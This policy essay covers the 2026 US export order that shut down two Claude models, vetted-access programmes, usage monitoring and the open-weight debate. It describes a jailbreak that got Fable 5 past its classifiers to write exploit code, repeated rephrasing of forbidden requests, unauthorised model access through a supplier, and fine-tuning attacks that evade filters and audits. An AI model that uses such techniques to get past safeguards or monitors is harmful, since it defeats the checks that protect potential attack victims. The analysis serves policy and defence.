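On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic could comply within hours because both models were closed and customers reached them only over the internet. No company can switch off a model for everyone once its weights are public. In November the department dropped its control on weights and tightened its control on the chips that run them.

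### The order and its grounds

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government had tested Fable 5 with Anthropic and approved its release, a person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

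The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon's researchers had used a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot.

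Moonshot is known for publishing its models' weights. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a foreign user could probably have done the same work with downloaded weights, which no American order would affect. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to the company, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a licence, without first making a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment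 to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second lets the department require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in listed countries will obtain it. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible but knows of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner regardless of country.

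### The terms on which access returned

The department eased the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

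On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

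Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement also inconvenienced users. The company promised the government early access to powerful models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant amount of computing power. A licence might impose similar duties, but Anthropic accepted these in private negotiations while its best products were offline. Because they were not set out in a regulation, other developers could not prepare to comply with them.

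The order affected other companies too. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. But Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking ability. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in response to that refusal.

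### Losses to users

Most of the documented losses were losses of access, and few have been estimated in money. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was asking the court for urgent relief, which gave it good reason to use strong language. It later dropped the case because access had returned, and its law firm discusses the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

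Legion's Canadian team would still have lost the models under a perfect nationality check, but American users would have kept them. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users.

The ban affected some users the government would presumably have wanted to help. Britain's AISI lost access while testing the models. The ban also covered security teams in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

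Anthropic's own losses are unclear. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus for its planned stock market listing warned investors that similar orders could follow and could do "significant reputational harm". The article gives no figure for losses from the June shutdown.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

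The order covered both ordinary exports and deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. The order was lawful only if Anthropic exported or released something when a person in Toronto typed a question and received an answer.

The department's past positions suggest otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that merely being able to access a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Congress also seems to have thought the bureau lacked the power to control remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would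 grant it, and the bill was still pending in June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that if a competitor can train a model on the answers, a practice called distillation, access gives away part of the technology. The essay responds by citing the treatment of compiled programs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If laborious reconstruction does not count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a model. Distillation may be easier and is certainly common, so the comparison isn't decisive. Even if the government's argument works, it justifies limits on customers who send millions of systematic queries, but hardly on a lawyer drafting a contract.

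Rozenshtein separates three things the government might claim to control, and the legal case is different for each.

| Object of control | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, since they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who request them |
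| Any use of the model | Doubtful | All foreign users |

The second theory avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. However, Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. He would also have had to show that Anthropic's filters failed badly enough to justify blocking harmless answers along with dangerous ones, and the two sides never agreed on whether they did.

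Sanctions law offers another route, since the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Harvard essay describes this route as weaker still. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which the Commerce Department could publish a temporary entry on its control list stating the technical properties that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

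No court ruled on any of this before Legion withdrew. The department has therefore shown that it can shut down a hosted model by sending a letter, but it has not established that the law allows this. Few companies would ignore such a letter to test its legality, given that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

### Why the same order would fail with open weights

Export law applies most naturally to model weights and fits hosted access poorly, but hosted access is easier to cut off. Once weights are published, they are usually exempt and nobody can retrieve them. The government ended hosted access to the two Claude models worldwide in one evening.

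If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, an order on June 12 would have come too late, because Amazon's report reached the government only after the release. The new classifier would not have applied to copies already downloaded, and the approved list of June 26 would have been pointless because organisations not on it could have used those copies.

A letter sent before a model is first uploaded might bind an American developer. To send one, officials would need a reason for concern before the public had used the model, but they had already tested Fable 5 and apparently approved it. Such a letter also would not bind Chinese laboratories, which publish most of the strongest open models.

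The order may have made open weights more attractive. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European independence in AI. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, can guard against losing its AI supplier overnight by keeping a downloaded model on its own servers, and customers who do this are also beyond the reach of the next order.

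### Chips, rented computing and hosting companies

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, claiming they work only where physical chokepoints exist. Inspectors can track chips by serial number but have no similar way to track copies of a file. The June shutdown is a partial counterexample, since the company that ran the servers was an effective chokepoint. For published weights, though, the argument is strong, because running a large model still requires expensive chips that few companies make.

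Four groups of companies remain within a government's reach.

| Who can be regulated | What they can do after publication | What they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and exporters | Refuse sales, which limits how many large models a country can train or run | Use of chips already abroad or made elsewhere |
| Data centres that rent out chips | Refuse large customers from listed countries | Small rentals and customers based elsewhere |
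| Sites that host model files | Take down the main download page | Copies on other sites or passed between users |
| Companies that run open models as a service | Identify, log and cut off users | Anyone who runs the model independently |

Export law has the most power over chips, which are goods that cross borders. It has much less power over a site that hosts a public file, because of the exemption for published material. A cloud company that runs an open model for foreign customers raises the same unsettled question as Fable 5. If Commerce was right in June, it could send that company the same letter, but the customers could then download the model and run it elsewhere.

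### The November rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the bureau issued a rule that brought rented computing under export control and avoided this legal problem by not declaring remote access to be an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, and it covers chips built into foreign equipment.

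"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one site or across sites linked to work as one. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold is around 750 H100s.

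At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company cannot train a model with that much compute on rented chips below the limit. It could, however, repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about four months, or spend the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined for an attacker in about one month.

The same rule formally removed entry 4E091, the only listed US control on AI models. The entry covered model weights, and the bureau had stopped enforcing it in 2025. At the same time, the bureau extended its hardware controls by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on. It made an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

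### Objections to controlling hardware

Hardware controls are better suited to slowing a rival state than to preventing misuse. With a model of 50 billion active parameters, one of AISI's longest hacking attempts takes about 10^19 operations. A server with eight H100s could do that many in about an hour at 40 per cent of its top speed, or in less than half a day at 4 per cent. A rule with a threshold of 750 chips would not affect a criminal who rents one server. The November rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it does not cover most hackers.

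Officials who count chips also cannot tell what the chips are used for. A Chinese hospital group that rents enough of them to analyse scans falls under the same rule as a laboratory training a cyberattack model. A government could ask data centres to inspect what customers run, but that would remove much of the privacy that leads people to choose open weights.

The burden falls largely on companies that have never published a model. Data centre operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies of chips. The public can comment until January 19, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for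 adding up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute.

It is unclear whether any of these controls will hold. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* argues that physical goods are difficult to regulate, software is harder, and access to a hosted model may be harder still. The claim about hosted models needs qualifying, because in June the difficulty lay in admitting only the right people, not in stopping all access. The claim about physical goods is a fair warning about chips. The bureau extended its licence requirement to five more countries because it feared that buyers were diverting chips, and those that have already reached unauthorised users can run any open model published from now on.

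## Monitored release: how vetted and hosted access would work

Chip controls apply after weights have spread, whereas monitored release limits who can use the model from the start. None of the rules described so far requires monitored release of open-weight developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI already run vetted-access programmes for the models they consider most dangerous in the hands of hackers. Their procedures show roughly what a developer would have to do if it could not publish a model above some threshold.

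### Two programmes for security work

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws, before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

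OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added further tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many security tasks. Blue relaxes those refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red adds models specialised in hacking, for organisations that test systems by breaking into them with permission. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

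Both programmes involve closed models, so they give selected users more access than the public gets. If a developer would otherwise have published its weights, the same procedure would reduce access for nearly everyone.

### Application, checks and agreement

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the organisations added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

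OpenAI takes applications and may ask an organisation about its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that holds a login nobody can copy. The identity check includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Without the key, a thief who stole an approved researcher's password would gain her access too.

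Verifying a user's purpose is harder than verifying their identity, which banks do every day. A request to find weak points in a bank's login page looks the same whether it comes from the bank's consultant or an attacker. OpenAI relies heavily on a contract to address this. Participants may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they must vouch for everything on the application form and report any change to it. Only an organisation's own staff may use the model, through accounts and keys that OpenAI has approved, and they may not share or resell access. The organisation must also pay any third-party claims that result from a breach, without the usual cap on its liability. A two-person security firm might hesitate to accept that clause, though a large bank can.

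Vetting every use of a general-purpose model would make little sense, because most people want it for translation, programming or office work. Anthropic avoids the problem by putting the more heavily safeguarded Fable models on general sale and limiting the Mythos models to approved partners. This works only as long as Anthropic keeps the weights to itself.

### Delivery through the provider's computers

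Once an organisation is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and with some newer models users must also select it for each request. OpenAI forbids its use in products for outside customers, who would then be using the model without having passed any check. By default, organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also register the network addresses they will send requests from, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

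Many businesses buy these models through a cloud company, which has to apply the same rules. Amazon offers Daybreak on its Bedrock service, but only to customers OpenAI has approved. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's rules for its most capable models apply on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own. A law on monitored release would probably have to bind cloud companies directly, because a cloud company that skipped the checks would make the developer's own checks ineffective.

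### Logs and who reads them

A provider that judges each request separately will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes users who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, when either conversation might be innocent by itself.

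Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept requests to these models and their answers for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Automated systems search the records for patterns. Employees cannot normally read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations the system has flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. For the Glasswing partners, the filters monitored for misuse without blocking it, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation. Defenders legitimately need answers that the filters would normally block, but without blocking, protection depends mainly on someone noticing the misuse afterwards.

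Anthropic had predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could lose it business if competitors did not follow, and they did not. In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor customers without keeping their data, and in September Anthropic offered something similar. Thirty days is still the default. Only eligible customers can avoid it, for a limited time, and Anthropic's offer covers the Fable models but not Mythos. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which presents this as a reversal, therefore goes too far.

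New systems from OpenAI and Anthropic can leave the records in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, while software searches them for signs of misuse. Under the design in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, but not the text, and can decide whether to act against the account. Under the design in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the alert goes to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well for a bank with a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but if a criminal group set up a company to get access, the alert would go to the criminals. A regulator would probably prefer OpenAI's design for that reason.

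Much of the technology is already in commercial use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of a model and found that fifteen build on systems that large providers already run. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them. Ansari considered none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

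### Suspension, leaks and incident reports

OpenAI can suspend a participant at its sole discretion and without a refund. It also withdraws access from individuals whose account security lapses, and they must then reapply with no guarantee of success. Verification can also fail. After finding a fault in its process, OpenAI removed access from the individuals affected and apologised to them.

In April, within weeks of Glasswing's launch, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had stolen from another company to guess the model's online location. They had apparently not used the model for attacks, and they still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

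Careful vetting of the partners could not have kept the group out, because it got in through a supplier. It is also worrying that, despite the monitoring, the group still had access when reporters heard of it. Still, a provider that finds such a route can close it, and the outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights.

OpenAI's contract requires customers to report suspected misuse to the company immediately, but it does not commit OpenAI to telling a government. A law would have to add that requirement, as the European Union has done for serious incidents, and would also have to cover the provider's suppliers.

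### Four forms of delivery

Hosted use is the most familiar way to give people access to a model without publishing its weights. The other ways give users more freedom and usually leave the provider with less control.

| Form of delivery | What the user can do | What the provider can see | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Ask questions and build software on the answers | Requests and answers, or only alarms if the customer holds the records | Close the stolen account |
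| Hosted fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with new examples | The training examples and the adapted model as well | Close the account and disable the adapted model |
| Research access in a secured environment | Study and alter the weights on approved machines | The experiments and whatever leaves the machines | Close a stolen account, but escaped weights are beyond recall |
| Download by approved users | Anything, including offline use | Who downloaded the file and when | Perhaps trace and sue the person responsible |

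Hosted fine-tuning suits people who would otherwise download a model to adapt it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which a customer uploads at least ten examples of good answers. OpenAI uses them to adjust the weights, then tests the resulting model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If the model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks it. No category deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so these tests would not be enough for a dual-use rule.

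A harmful training set can also look harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested eight known attacks that an ordinary content filter on the training data could not detect. An AI auditor that could inspect the data and question the model before and after training caught the attacks 56.2 per cent of the time, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of innocent fine-tuning jobs. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious. The auditor would catch about 11 of those and flag about 100 innocent jobs, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. Human reviewers could manage that workload, but about nine malicious jobs would get through.

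OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Google still offers hosted tuning of its Gemini models (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*), and Amazon lets customers build custom versions of its Nova models (AWS, *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*). Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Thinking Machines can refuse a suspicious job, but the customer can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

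In a secured environment, researchers would log in to machines that hold the weights and run their experiments there. They could inspect the model, change it and take away their results, but not the weights. The operator would have to limit how much data leaves, as under the American export rule of January 2025. This would be awkward for people who study a model's internal workings, because their raw measurements can take up more space than the weights.

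Model-sharing sites already offer restricted downloads. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes a gate that requires users to share their username and email address with the model's author before they can download the files. The author can ask further questions and approve people individually or automatically. Authors can also download a list of who has access and withdraw access at any time, but withdrawal only stops further downloads. To satisfy a dual-use law, the site would need proper identity checks, since anyone can open a second email account. It would also have to look for re-uploaded copies. An exact copy is easy to recognise from its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

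None of the four forms is open-weight release, because none lets the general public download the weights. The first two are hosted access, since the weights stay with the provider. A secured environment is closer to a visit to the laboratory. Approved download looks most like open release to the people admitted, who can do whatever they like with their copy, but everyone else is excluded. If approval is automatic for anybody with an email address, the model is still open-weight in practice, although the provider has a list of names.

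### Why licence terms are not enough

A developer could instead publish the weights and forbid dangerous uses in the licence, but many do not. Among the top 500 open-weight models, 61.4 per cent have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). About a fifth come with rules on acceptable use. Standard open-source licences cannot contain such rules, because the accepted definition of open source does not allow a licence to restrict fields of use.

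Licence restrictions tend to disappear as people build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives of models with restrictive licences often carry more permissive ones. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed models into the software that uses them and found that only 0.4 per cent of software projects kept the obligations in AI-specific licences, compared with 25.3 per cent for copyleft licences, an older type that requires derivatives to keep the same terms.

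These studies measure whether programmers include the licence terms. A programmer who omits them has not necessarily used the model for anything forbidden, and the original terms may still bind her, but later users may never learn that the terms exist. The title of *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) suggests that tools for checking whether people obey the restrictions are also lacking.

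In the best-known case of forbidden use, Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its open models served Chinese military purposes. Even if Meta could prove what had happened, a California court order would do little against a military laboratory abroad. A licence probably has some effect on ordinary companies with assets and a reputation. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises owners who need compliance to add a contract or restrict access, since "a restrictive license is not enforcement".

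### The tiered proposal

Özcan and colleagues suggest in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should keep publishing most models freely. If a model exceeds a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. The proposal is based on the dbGaP genetic archive in the United States and the UK Biobank, which share sensitive medical data with approved scientists who must meet security standards. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they would not have access to the raw weights.

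Government AI safety institutes would define the thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long. Developers could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a release is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues give no figures for the thresholds. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of the open tiers.

The general idea is sound, but the tiers seem to me<br>

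 to be in the wrong order for the most dangerous models. Vetted researchers would get the download, which nobody can recall after a leak, while a wider group would use the safer sandbox. The comparison with medical archives also has limits. A leaked set of patient records harms the people in it, whereas leaked weights are a working tool for anyone who finds them. For a model that is dangerous because of what it can do, it would be safer to keep even trusted researchers in the secured environment and allow approved downloads only at a lower level of risk.

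They also want developers to plan staged releases, giving more people access to a model as evidence of its safety accumulates. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how quickly a developer can move between stages. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to the public. On June 9 it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, and Amazon's researchers soon found a way past them. If a law required stages, officials would need to see the evidence for moving from one to the next, and the developer would need to be able to return to an earlier stage, which is possible with hosted access but not after the weights are published.

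### Privacy, offline use and repeatable research

The privacy objection is stronger for monitored use than for monitored training. A regulator that inspects a training run learns about one company's project, while a hosted model's records can contain medical histories, legal advice and trade secrets. Storing those records under the customer's own encryption keys is a reasonable answer for large organisations, and Anthropic says it developed its version with more than 100 of them. This helps individuals less. OpenAI's new system, for example, is available to eligible business and API customers but not to people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. All versions still use software to scan what users write.

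Offline use is harder to accommodate. A ship with a poor connection or a laboratory that keeps its network off the internet needs the weights on its own machines, where the provider cannot monitor their use. Such users could apply for an approved download or use an open model below the threshold. The open model would be less capable, but perhaps not by much, since the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months. A low threshold would make using an open model much less attractive.

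Researchers have a different complaint, which is that a hosted model can be withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for most models, but preview versions may get only two weeks. On December 11, 2026, the company will shut off o3, the closed model it compared with gpt-oss when deciding that gpt-oss was safe to publish. Outsiders will still be able to download and retest gpt-oss, but most will be unable to rerun the comparison. When OpenAI retires a model, fine-tuned versions of it also become unavailable.

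OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running, but a scientist with a small grant can't afford it. A law could require developers to keep retired versions in a secured environment, where researchers could check earlier results without the developer releasing the weights.

### Who decides, and who is left out

The companies currently decide whom to admit. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind the result or overrule it. Glasswing's launch partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large sellers of security software. A smaller competitor without access could reasonably feel that Anthropic had given its larger rivals an advantage.

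Even with restricted downloads, applicants may not know why they were rejected. A Stanford laboratory that shares medical models on Hugging Face asks applicants for evidence of ethics training. It complained in a forum post, *Gated Models*, that the site did not show applicants why they had been rejected. A robotics researcher posting as hallowheart, who gave the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation, had to ask Meta publicly whether more information would help, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*.

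Companies could meet much of this objection by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for decisions, giving written reasons and allowing appeals to someone outside the company. They may reply that detailed reasons teach impostors how to pass next time. That is true of some reasons, but telling an applicant that a certificate is missing would hardly help an impostor. Letting a government decide who gets access would not remove the problem either. After the worldwide shutdown in June, the Commerce Department could change its list of approved Mythos 5 users at any time.

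Poorer countries would probably lose the most. Daybreak is not available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key. Glasswing includes roughly 200 organisations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands to need such tools. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that a strict policy could leave most of the world without access to some models, but think it may still be the safest course.

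Security work brings some benefit to people outside the programme, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, users everywhere get the fix. A university in Nairobi that wants to adapt a model to a local language would not benefit from others' access in this way. It could use hosted fine-tuning if a provider served its country, or apply for an approved download. Regional institutes could also vet local applicants and run secured environments for them, though someone would have to pay for the machines.

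Excluded users can also turn to another developer. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. Vetted access had given the defenders about half a year to find and fix flaws first.

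## The American dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Within two weeks more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against limits on open weights, and in August the government reportedly left open-weight models out of its new voluntary safety review. By December members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let officials block a dangerous model. The main parties disagree about whether the strongest models should have to pass a test before anyone publishes them, and about what a government could do with a model that failed, but none of them wants to ban open weights entirely.

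### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It surprised Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot says it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and concedes that it does not match the top closed models overall (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)). By the usual formula, a model with that many active parameters would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly eleven times what DeepSeek used for V3. Kimi K3 therefore probably fell below the old American threshold.

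Officials complained about distillation. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign developers whose models were "stealing from our great companies". PPC Land recounts reports from the same week that parts of the administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. In June, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign against the company so far.

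Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, doubts the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Claude Fable 5. The June shutdown left little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, but the timing doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

An accusation of distillation, even if true, is a poor safety reason to restrict a model, because it concerns how the developer made the model. A ban on those grounds would cover harmless models distilled from a competitor's and miss dangerous models whose developers copied no one.

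### What the signatories want

On July 24 a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The letter had 235 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 a day later, according to Microsoft.

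Much of the letter is about money and control. A start-up or university can build on a published model without paying to train one, and use a small, cheap model for simple work. Open weights create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as among model developers. Customers keep their own data and aren't locked in to one supplier. These arguments are strong, and the June shutdown of two Claude models had just shown the risk of relying on a single provider.

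The safety argument is weaker. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think openness helps more than it hurts, because outsiders can find flaws and develop safeguards, and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They compare open weights with open-source software, but a software fix protects whoever installs it, while attackers would keep using the flawed model. Programmers can also read source code to see how a program works, but they can learn very little from a list of weights without long research.

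The signatories ask policymakers to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", but an open model's harms might not be demonstrated until it is too late to stop its release.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. This doesn't make the signatories wrong, and the closed-model companies have the opposite interest.

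OpenAI's position is harder to determine. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics such as David Sacks objected. OpenAI and Google were missing from the letter at first, and press coverage focused on their absence. Both had signed by July 27. OpenAI's two positions are compatible in principle, since a company can oppose prohibition and "premature" restrictions, as the signatories do, and still think some models too dangerous to publish. OpenAI had itself published gpt-oss after testing it. But its signature is weak evidence of conviction because it followed several days of bad publicity.

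### Anthropic's refusal

According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, as calling the missing names "far more interesting" than the signatures. Others said more bluntly that open weights compete with Anthropic's business.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given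 only to an army.

His second fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will not reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he opposes banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about. A ban would protect companies like his from competition, while attackers would still have their copies of the models.

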